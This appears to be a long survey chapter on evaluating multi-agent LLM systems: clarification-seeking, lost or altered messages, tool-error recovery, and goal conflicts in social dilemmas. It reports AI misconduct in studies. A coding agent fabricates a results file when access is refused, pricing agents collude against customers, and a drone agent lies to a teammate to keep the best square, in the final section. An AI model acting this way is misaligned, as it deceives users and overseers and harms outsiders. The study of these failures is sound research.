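Agents seldom ask for missing information unless designed to. Wen and colleagues gave three research agents questions with the important details removed and no hint that anything was missing. On these questions, the vaguest in the study, an agent running on GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13–18% of runs, depending on the set of questions. The other two, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% or less. In 48–93% of runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that details were missing.

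The resulting reports looked sound, and their citations were no less accurate than before, but they often answered a different question. One original question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Stating an assumption did not prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four conditions, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is severe and any guess is likely to be wrong, so this result does not mean that stating assumptions is harmful.

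Newer models still seem to ask for clarification only rarely when instructions are unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the programs that turn a model into an agent. When part of the task was vague or missing, agents asked in an average of 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so results from one model in one harness may reflect the harness more than the model.

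Models sometimes miss conflicts in their instructions, but they also fail to report conflicts they can detect. He et al. asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When it had to carry out such instructions, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and openly choosing a resolution in 9%. GPT-4o, an older model, answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found the same pattern with ambiguous questions, and models asked for clarification even less often when they also received retrieved documents. Agents in a team nearly always receive material from other agents, so they may be especially unlikely to ask, although this study tested models on their own.

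Teams do better when one part of the system is responsible for asking questions. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, separated spotting missing information from writing code. Their team of agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

In a team, designers must also decide which agents can ask clarifying questions. In *MAC*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested a booking service in which a supervisor passes requests to specialists in areas such as restaurants and trains. The supervisor might ask how many people are coming, while the restaurant agent might ask which cuisine they prefer. With GPT-4o, average success rose from 53.7% with no questions to 54.9% when only the specialists could ask, 55.5% when only the supervisor could, and 58.4% when both could. The paper's headline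 gain of 7.8 points compares the best of five runs in each condition, so the average gain of 4.7 points is a fairer estimate.

Agents can also question each other. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, studied errors in 824 logs of messages between agents. Missing details accounted for 29.1% of the errors, and words that meant different things to sender and receiver for 27.3%. They then trained a separate module to read each message passed between agents and ask a short question if something looked wrong. This improved accuracy by at most 4.69% and added less than 10% to costs and running time. The gain may be modest partly because a question can recover a detail that the sender left out, but helps less if the sender confidently believes a false fact.

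### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything is of little use to someone who wants to delegate a task. Pu and colleagues told agents that information might be missing and gave them a tool for asking a simulated user. The share of runs in which an agent asked ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash on programming tasks to 97% for GPT-5.2 on tasks that involved many different tools. On the latter tasks, the answers raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much while asking in only 73% of runs, and it asked fewer questions in those runs.

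Agents ask fewer questions when the user seems busy. When Pu and colleagues described the user as waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124. The agent's partial-progress score also rose less with the executive, by 16.7 points compared with 25.6 with the helpful user.

Good questions can also save time. In the booking service, letting both levels ask questions cut the average conversation from 6.5 turns to 4.9, because the agents collected what they needed early. Poor questions add turns. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks a coding agent to "organize" a list. One model immediately asks whether this means sorting, and in which order. Another asks about the structure of the items and takes three turns to reach the sorting order.

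Telling a model to ask for clarification does not reliably produce good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. A test that only counts questions would give such a model a high score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids this by pairing each case in which an agent should ask with a similar one in which it should act, so an agent that always asks or never asks fails at least one case in each pair.

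### Scoring a run with no correct reading

The usual solution is to score a vague request against the original, complete one, but this can be unfair to the agents. In AM-Bench, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions. When Huang and colleagues removed the rules about what the agents were allowed to do, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but succeeded in none, because every finished run broke a rule the agents had not been given. This result measures the risk to a user who forgets to mention a rule, but it is a poor measure of the agents' judgement.

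Scoring against the original also penalises agents for asking questions that nobody answers. Huang and colleagues calculated a second score, in which each run where the agent asked a question received the average result that the same model and harness achieved with full instructions. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous, so a missing goal went from being the worse fault to the milder one. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while a complete gap was easier to recognise. For missing rules, the second score was still only 3.2%. The method is optimistic because it assumes that a single question recovers everything the agent lacks.

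A simulated user who holds the missing facts gives a more direct measure, if the user answers only what the agent asks. Testers still have to check how the agent reached its answer. *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a small study posted on a forum, describes nine runs of a coding task that left an important decision open. In five runs the agent stopped to ask, as the study's rules required. In the other four it guessed and still passed every test.

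A simulated user has no original answer to give about a contradictory request unless the tester decides in advance which requirement the user meant. Otherwise, the tester can fairly score only whether the agent disclosed the conflict. For example, if a request sets two conflicting lengths for an email, a five-sentence version and a ten-sentence version each break one requirement, so neither deserves a higher score. But if the agent includes a note about the conflict with either version, the user can fix the request.

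## Lost, late, incomplete and altered messages

Communication between agents can fail even when each agent does its job properly. Suppose the worker in the book-finding team finds two good titles and sends them to the verifier with the supporting posts. The message can still be lost, delayed, cut short or altered on the way. Zhou and colleagues catalogued such faults from 31 communication standards and earlier studies. Most of them fall into seven kinds.

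| Fault | What reaches the verifier | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | Nothing | The verifier is still waiting |
| Delay | The right message, but after the deadline | A timer runs out |
| Stale replay | A message from an earlier search | An old time or task number |
| Duplication | The same message twice | Two messages with the same number |
| Partial content | Both titles, but no posts | A check that every title has a post |
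| Altered meaning | A different title from the one the worker sent | A fresh look at the forum |
| Broken format | Text that the receiving software can't read | An error from that software |

Many network problems never reach the agents. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network in 3,600 runs, and in 36.0% of them they recorded no effect on the messages agents received. A fixed delay sometimes made a message late and sometimes caused a timeout. Damaged packets, the small units in which networks carry data, never led an agent to accept an altered message, and duplicated packets never produced a duplicated message. Duplicate messages did appear when software resent a request. Altered and duplicated messages may therefore come more from the software that runs the agents than from the network.

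### A test on 100 tasks

The October 2026 study covers more than 29,000 runs. Its 100 tasks come from five domains: a simulated online shop, administration pages ("Admin"), a simulated forum, bugs in real software projects, and office work at a simulated company. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

Each model ran in three structures: a chain, a supervisor team and the study's "flat" team. The flat team is best thought of as having two routes, because the worker's evidence reaches the final decision-maker both directly and through the verifier.

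In the main experiment, one fault removed the request to the worker. Under five others, the evidence the worker had gathered arrived incomplete, altered, out of date, too late or not at all. Additional runs removed or altered an observation, the result that a tool or website returns.

Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task, though some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Among tasks that the same team had solved without faults, the chain and supervisor teams failed 96.5–97.2%, and the two-route team failed 36.8–61.6%, depending on the model. These rates are high partly because the basic teams had no way to resend a lost message.

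### Messages that still parse

Of all failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and incomplete evidence alone accounted for 69.6% of these silent failures. When evidence arrived incomplete, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, compared with 26.3% for altered evidence, 10.0% for out-of-date evidence and 2.3% for lost requests. Neither late nor missing evidence caused any silent failures.

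The software can still read an incomplete message and pass it on, so the agent itself has to notice that something is missing. In one forum task, the worker's evidence arrived without three required fields, and the verifier approved it.

This run counted as a failure even though its answer was correct. Requiring a verifier to reject incomplete evidence is reasonable, because a verifier that approves unsupported titles will eventually approve a wrong one. But the study doesn't report how many silent failures ended with a correct answer, so the share of users who would have received a wrong answer could be well below 20.7%.

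Agents working alone have the same weakness. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent design by altering what their tools returned. The models included GPT-4.1 mini and a Llama model, both now old. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which the tool call went wrong, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned poor data.

### When a loss can be repaired

A lost message does little harm if the team can still get the information some other way. The Admin tasks show this most clearly. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded after a message went missing, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B in that order. All of these runs had succeeded without the fault.

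| Structure | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7 / 72.4 / 56.2 | 72.2 / 75.9 / 35.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Supervisor team | 94.6 / 75.0 / 55.1 | 62.5 / 75.0 / 34.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Two-route team | 87.0 / 75.0 / 55.1 | 75.9 / 78.6 / 34.7 | 94.4 / 96.4 / 100 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because each model has its own set of tasks that it solved in clean runs.

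In an Admin task, the worker opens a series of pages and reads their tables. If one table is lost on its way back, the worker often reads another that contains what it needs. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 DeepSeek runs, by the chain and the supervisor team, in which an observation was lost. The worker received a later table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. Lost requests probably did limited harm for a similar reason, though the traces cover only lost observations.

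The evidence message comes after browsing ends. None of the 110 matching runs made another tool call after losing it, so neither structure could recover. In the two-route team, a second copy was already on its way to the decision-maker.

In the forum, programming and office tasks, the worker had only one chance to read a page. When a request or observation was lost, no matched run in these domains succeeded under any structure. When only the evidence message was lost, the two-route team still succeeded in 92.7–100% of forum runs, 78.9–100% of programming runs and 42.9–100% of office runs, but in at most 53.3% of shopping runs.

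The study's book-title task has the same pattern. A second route can still deliver the titles if the evidence is lost, but not if the request is lost, because then the worker never looks for any.

### The most harmful fault depends on the task

No single fault was the worst in every domain. These are the failure rates for the two-route team:

| Domain | Altered evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
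| Online shop | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Programming | 3.1% | 100% |

Admin tasks were less sensitive to both faults. The forum, office and programming tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so a message with a missing part broke the rules even if the rest of it was true. In the shop, the worker may already have completed the purchase when an altered message spoils the proof of it, so some of the 99.6% may be runs in which the team did what the user wanted but could no longer show it.

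In the programming tests, losing the whole evidence message left most runs unaffected, while losing part of it made every run fail. This is probably because the decision-maker can rely on the complete copy from the other route when nothing reaches the verifier. When an incomplete message arrives, the verifier approves it, and the bad approval counts against the team. A tester who only deletes whole messages would therefore conclude that this team was robust.

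### What a second route adds

Across all faults in the main experiment, the two-route team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the supervisor team. Almost all of this advantage came from faults in the evidence message. Compared with the chain, the second route raised success by 66.5 percentage points when the evidence disappeared and by 42.3 points when it was wrong. For faults in requests and observations, the difference was less than one point.

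The size of the overall gap therefore depends on which faults the testers chose. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence message. In the comparison of stages, only two of the five faults did, and the average gain over the chain works out to about 22 points. The second route also had a built-in advantage because it carried a copy of the evidence taken before the fault. If both routes ran through the same faulty software, they might fail together.

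On a shared set of faulted runs, changing the model repaired only 0.2–4.5% of the failures, while changing to the two-route structure repaired 19.3–27.0%. None of the three models is among the strongest available today, but even a much better one couldn't use evidence it never received.

The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the chain's runs and 16.6% of the two-route team's. Because visible failures became much rarer, silent ones made up 51.6% of the two-route team's failures, compared with 18.6% of the chain's.

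### Resending and checking

Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies in another 1,098 runs. One resends messages that fail to arrive and discards duplicates. The other checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires and, if not, fetches the evidence again.

The unprotected teams failed 106 runs. Resending and discarding messages repaired 67.9% of these failures, and checking repaired the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Every run with lost or duplicated messages failed without protection and succeeded with resending and discarding. Checking raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete evidence and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence with altered identifying details. Out-of-date messages did no harm in these tasks, with or without protection.

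These perfect scores come from one family of tasks and from faults that the remedies were built to handle. Scores were lower in a separate test on forum tasks, where checking raised success to 77.8%, from 44.4% with incomplete evidence and 33.3% with altered evidence. Runs without faults also reached 77.8%, so checking made up for the faults but could not help with tasks that the team would have failed anyway.

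Checking works only if sound evidence is still available somewhere, because forwarding the corrupted message again repeats the error. With both remedies in place, the chain succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the original evidence message, but in none of 18 when it also affected the messages sent to repair it. The two-route team withstood the fault in both situations but failed all 18 runs when the fault affected both of its routes. With so few runs, even 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a true success rate of about 82%.

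Measuring only final success can also miss failures by the verifier. In one follow-up test, the unprotected two-route team completed every task, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of runs. The check removed these errors without changing the success rate. It added little overhead because it fetched evidence again only when something was missing, which saved two network requests per clean run, or 13–15%, compared with fetching it again every time.

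### Faulty replies from the model

AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), creates faults one step earlier, in the reply an agent receives from its model. It intercepts the reply inside the program that connects the agent to the model's server, so the tester doesn't have to change the agent's code. The agent may receive a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters or text in the wrong format. The project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 settings that combine these faults with different schedules and positions in the run.

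A fault in a model's reply can be harder to repair than a damaged message between agents, because the agent that sent the message still has the original. When AgentChaos cuts off the model's reply, the worker never sees the rest and can only get it by asking the model again.

The project tested five systems with four models, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows the average number of percentage points that four of the systems lost across the faults on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

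| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (a debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (a conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the project page's results, MapCoder lost the most with all four models, but the order of the other teams changed. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models. These results contradict the page's description of the ranking as identical for all four models. They support the narrower conclusion that a pipeline that can't return to an earlier step is fragile whichever of these models it uses. According to the code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, Tan and colleagues also rebuilt every system in a single framework, so the original programs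 might behave differently.

Some losses were much larger than the averages. MapCoder lost up to 62.4 points when a fault hit every call and up to 86.4 points when several faults occurred together. According to the notes published with the AgentChaos software, a single fault early in a pipeline could cut the success rate by 83.9%. By contrast, a single agent with tools lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks. It may have recovered well, or it may have solved so few tasks in clean runs that its score could not fall much.

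Cut-off replies lowered performance more than any other fault type, because half a plan looks like a complete short plan and the next agent starts to work from it. Server errors and timeouts did less harm because the systems usually detected them and retried. Garbled characters lowered performance by less than seven points.

Cut-off replies were also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards. The methods tested identified only 4.3% of them correctly, although they recognised about half of all faults. AgentChaos reports that developers tend to blame the model for the poor result. Truncation is easier to catch when a reply has reached the length limit, because the server can attach a label giving that as the reason it stopped, and ordinary code can check the label before any agent uses the text.

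### Malformed calls and the wording of errors

In the AgentChaos tests, faults in tool calls did less damage than faults in text. A tool call has a fixed format, so a broken one often produces an error that the agent can respond to. The agent should usually repeat the call after a temporary failure. If the call was malformed, it should correct the mistake, for example by filling in an empty field. If the service refuses permission, it should stop and tell the user.

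Whether an agent responds correctly to a failed tool call depends partly on where the error text appears, as Woo and colleagues found in November 2026 in a study of 13 open models. In their first experiment, the error appeared in the tool's reply, where software normally puts it. After a temporary failure, five of the six models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. After a malformed call, these five corrected it in 2–80% of cases. When the researchers put the same error in a note in the user's message, the five models almost always responded correctly to both types of failure.

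That version of the note replaced the record of the failed call, and this replacement led Llama models to misjudge when to stop. After permission was refused, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the normal error, in 2% when the note replaced the record, and in 100% when the record stayed and the note followed in a new message. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, even an explicit order not to call any more tools failed in all 60 attempts, while a new user message worked in 59 of 60. Excluding these two models, keeping the record made almost no difference on average in the invented scenarios.

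Woo and colleagues then built software that detects errors and adds the note, along with advice on what to do. On one benchmark of tool failures, this raised success by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another, it had no measurable effect. The rules for recognising errors limited the gain, because they produced the right advice for only 29.8% of errors on the first benchmark. In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in a third of the runs with one model and half with another.

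Advice can also make recovery worse. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) compared specific advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn, in agents working on a software-development site. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.33 points, made no difference to GPT-4.1 mini and raised GPT-4.1's by 1.06 points, though missing runs leave the last two results uncertain. In a separate experiment, the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol did 7.91 points worse with advice.

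With the advice, GPT-4o mini failed 20 runs that it completed with the neutral reminder. In all 20, the site had returned a request to wait one or five seconds, and the agent gave up without calling another tool. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked, and the model may have applied this to a brief wait. Gupta could not isolate that instruction as the cause, but the contrast with Woo's notes, which matched the advice to the type of error, makes it plausible. A revised version that also gave agents information about what had already happened raised correct results from 142 to 161 out of 192.

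Mismatched message formats can cause errors even when testers inject no fault. When Woo and colleagues compared programs for running models, llama.cpp could not read some of Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls, and vLLM and SGLang rejected conversations that contained several calls in one message. Each of the three programs ended at least 120 runs with errors. The model scored 0.34–0.41 with these programs and 0.81–0.85 with the researchers' own, so a tester who looked only at the score could easily have blamed the model.

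Repeating a failed call is safe only if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Suppose an agent orders the two books and the shop's confirmation is lost. The agent sees a timeout, but the order may have gone through, and a second attempt could buy the books again. Woo and colleagues tested only tools where this risk did not arise or was not measured. For payments and other actions with lasting effects, they advise checking whether the first attempt succeeded before trying again.

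## Agents with conflicting goals

A team can fail because its agents pursue different goals, even when every message arrives intact and every instruction is clear. A goal-conflict test turns a cooperative team into a mixed-motive one. The agents share one goal in the clean run, but their goals partly clash in the perturbed run. Each agent's instructions still make sense by themselves, unlike in a test that uses contradictory requests.

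Testers create the conflict in four main ways. A principal, in the last row, is a person or organisation that an agent acts for.

| Change to the team | Why goals clash | Example from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | Each agent earns points for its own part of the job | A warehouse packer loses points while it waits for a slow picker |
| Private payoffs | Each agent keeps what it earns | Three sellers compete for the same customers |
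| A scarce shared resource | What one agent uses, the others can't | Five agents draw computing power from one server |
| Different principals | The people giving the orders disagree | A chief executive and an engineer give one assistant opposing orders |

### Social dilemmas and Pareto efficiency

Many of these tests are social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each does better individually by not cooperating. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs:

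| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by defecting, and the same is true for B. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other possible outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. An efficient outcome can still be very unfair. For example, the outcome in which A gets 3 and B gets 0 is efficient, because A would get less in any other outcome.

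Negotiations can also be inefficient without anyone being cheated. Suppose a company and a town negotiate over the site of a factory and the wages it will pay. The company assigns 80 of its 100 points to the site and 20 to wages, and the town does the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If the company chooses the site and the town sets the wages, each gets 80.

Shared resources add time to the problem. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish it every month, and the fish that remain then double in number, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 11, the lake is empty in the fourth month:

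| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 39 tons, compared with 120 if they had all taken 10 tons a month for a year.

Agents are tempted to overfish because the whole group shares the resulting loss. If one agent takes 11 tons and the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 98 tons. To refill it, the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50, which is 0.4 tons less per agent if they share the cut equally. The agent that overfished is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four are each 0.4 tons behind and the group has lost a ton overall.

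### From GovSim to newer models

The lake comes from GovSim, a test introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents running on the same model privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then discuss it. A run lasts up to 12 months, and the fish stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

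The original results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource in 8 of 15 runs, while most of the other models never did. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%.

They also tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a greedy newcomer. Four agents running on GPT-4o had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, a drop that could be due to chance, but the average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 tons. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

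Another test from before 2025, by Abdelnabi and colleagues, has six parties with different priorities negotiate over five issues. In the cooperative version, all six look for a compromise. Other versions include a greedy party or a saboteur. The other parties can bargain with a greedy party because it still wants a deal, though a lopsided one. The saboteur version is closer to a test with an agent inserted to do harm, because the saboteur doesn't want a deal.

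Newer models still exhaust shared resources when supplies are tight. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refilled faster or slower depending on the condition. They told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply and did not let the agents communicate. Each team consisted of four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet demand, all three models preserved it. When demand was 20% above the fastest possible refill rate, they requested an average of 1.21 times that rate in the first 12 rounds. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, so the agents had less energy later.

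In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a lake in a version of GovSim write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. An agent that caught less than seven units in a round had to draw on its savings, and it starved if these ran out. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in each condition. When the lake could yield far more than the agents needed, the community lasted 12 rounds without starvation in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. This gain is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the community succeeded in none of the 40 runs without laws and one of the 40 with them.

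### Does stronger reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and early evidence suggested that this made them less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared, so each player gains by free-riding, or letting the others contribute. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than traditional models, which almost never did.

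By 2026, this difference had disappeared in the simplest games. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, each played once. All six models defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning. Defecting is the best choice in these games for a player that cares only about its own points.

The same models cooperated more when the rules rewarded cooperation. The two most effective changes were contracts and a mediator that players could ask to choose for them. A contract can remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now scores 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector scores 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also encouraged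 cooperation, but the effect weakened sharply when partners changed.

Some apparent selfishness in older models was confusion. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The control was a "harmony game", in which cooperating is always best for the player. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. Without this control, a tester could mistake a model that misreads the payoffs for a selfish one.

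In the prisoner's dilemma itself, the newer models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one. The models differed most from one another in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one. A company whose agent negotiates with GPT-5.2 might therefore avoid announcing which round is the last.

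The comparison between generations doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer models also had different training. They also had to explain every decision, while the older models did so only in a separate set of runs. When De Melo and colleagues gave the newer models less room to reason, those models still beat the older ones in the harmony game, so some of the improvement probably came from training.

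Reasoning also raised the success rate in Rehm's scarcest condition, from 2.5% to 27.5%. Together, these results suggest that stronger reasoning makes agents follow their incentives more closely, which hurts the group when the incentives favor defecting and helps it when they favor cooperation. Designers may therefore gain more from changing the incentives than from switching models.

### Collusion, alliances and unwanted jobs

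*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports small experiments on failures that arise from how agents interact. In several of the experiments, an agent's private gain conflicts with the good of the group.

One of these tested for collusion. Three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 per unit to supply. In each of ten rounds, they set prices and could message each other, and the cheapest seller won the sale. Competition should push prices down towards 10. A run counted as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions stressed long-term returns, and three of five when the agents were also given a patient, profit-seeking persona. No prompt mentioned collusion. With only five runs per condition, the differences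 between the prompts could easily be due to chance.

High prices also aren't enough to prove collusion. Huang and colleagues' formal definition requires that the prospect of retaliation keep each seller from undercutting the others, but the experiment measured prices, not retaliation. A tester could check for retaliation by ordering one seller to cut its price for a round. If the others respond with a brief price war and then return to the high price, the case for collusion is much stronger.

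Collusion also shows why a tester has to decide whose welfare counts. By keeping the price high, the three sellers solve their own social dilemma, but their customers pay more. A tester who scored only the agents' outcomes would count this as a success.

In another experiment, agents left unrewarding work for each other. Three agents had five rounds to divide a project's three steps among themselves, and they knew the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed. Two of three runs failed when one step offered much less reward for the time it took, and all three failed when two steps did.

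A third experiment gave five agents a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests exceeded 20, the server cut everyone's share so sharply that much of its capacity went to waste. For example, if all five asked for 8, each received 2, whereas they would each have received 4 if they had all asked for 4. The agents saw a report on these cuts after every round, but some still refused to reduce their requests. Telling them to put the system first improved efficiency but did not eliminate the waste.

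### One agent serving several users

Goals can also conflict within a single agent's instructions if it works for several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues first released in April 2026 and later extended to 26 models, tests this in three office scenarios:

- Users with different levels of authority make conflicting requests, and the agent must decide which to carry out.
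- Some users may see confidential records and others may not, and the agent must serve the first group without leaking anything to the second.
- Several people need to meet, and the agent must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

Conflict lowered performance even for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with the best average score, dropped only from 94.2% to 91.2%. The correct answer in these cases follows from a stated rule that higher authority wins, so the scenario measures whether an agent applies a rule, not whether it can find a fair compromise.

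The models made different trade-offs when handling confidential records. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting information but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for protection and 84.1 for helping. Its protection score was 99.7 in the first round and fell over ten rounds of conversation, a decline that a short test would not have shown.

Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that played the users with a weaker one, success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points.

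A rerun of the meetings tested how much of the difficulty came from having several users. It kept the same constraints but used a single organiser who had everyone's calendar. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models in this comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of that gain may have come from having all the information in one place.

A similar check on clashing instructions gave a less clear result. When the agent received only the request from a user with top authority, accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 points for GPT-4o mini. It barely changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these last two models, the requests in the conflict cases may have been harder to carry out regardless of the conflict.

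### Measuring more than task success

A team of agents with conflicting goals can complete its task in an undesirable way, so a tester needs several measures, not just task completion.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total gain ÷ largest possible total gain | Waste that leaves the whole group worse off |
| Individual loss | Each agent's gain in the clean run − its gain under conflict | Who pays for the conflict |
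| Share of the surplus | (Price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost) | A one-sided deal |
| Time to agreement | Rounds until everyone accepts, with failed talks counted separately | Deadlock |
| Cost to outsiders | For example, price paid − competitive price | Collusion |

GPT-4o's average catch in GovSim was 66 tons per agent out of a possible 120, an efficiency of 55%. Its survival rate was almost the same, at 53%, but the two measures can differ. A group whose agents each catch one ton a month would always survive, with an efficiency of 10%.

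One agent can exploit another even when the team's total score is good. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a drone that could see the whole map reported the values of the target squares to a second drone. The second drone chose a square, then the first took one of those left. Both had instructions to put the team's score first and their own second. In all eight runs, the first drone misreported values, 56.2% of them on average.

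In a published example, the first drone presented the best square as worthless or mediocre and a middling one as the best. The second drone chose the middling square, and the first kept the best for itself. Over four rounds, the first drone scored 8 and the second 4. If the first had been honest and the second had chosen the best square each time, the scores would have been 4 and 8. The team's total is 12 either way, and so is any measure of equality that ignores which drone got which score. Only a comparison of each drone's score with an honest run exposes the lie. (The table for this example labels the true and reported values the other way round from the study's text. The drones' choices make sense only if the text is right.)

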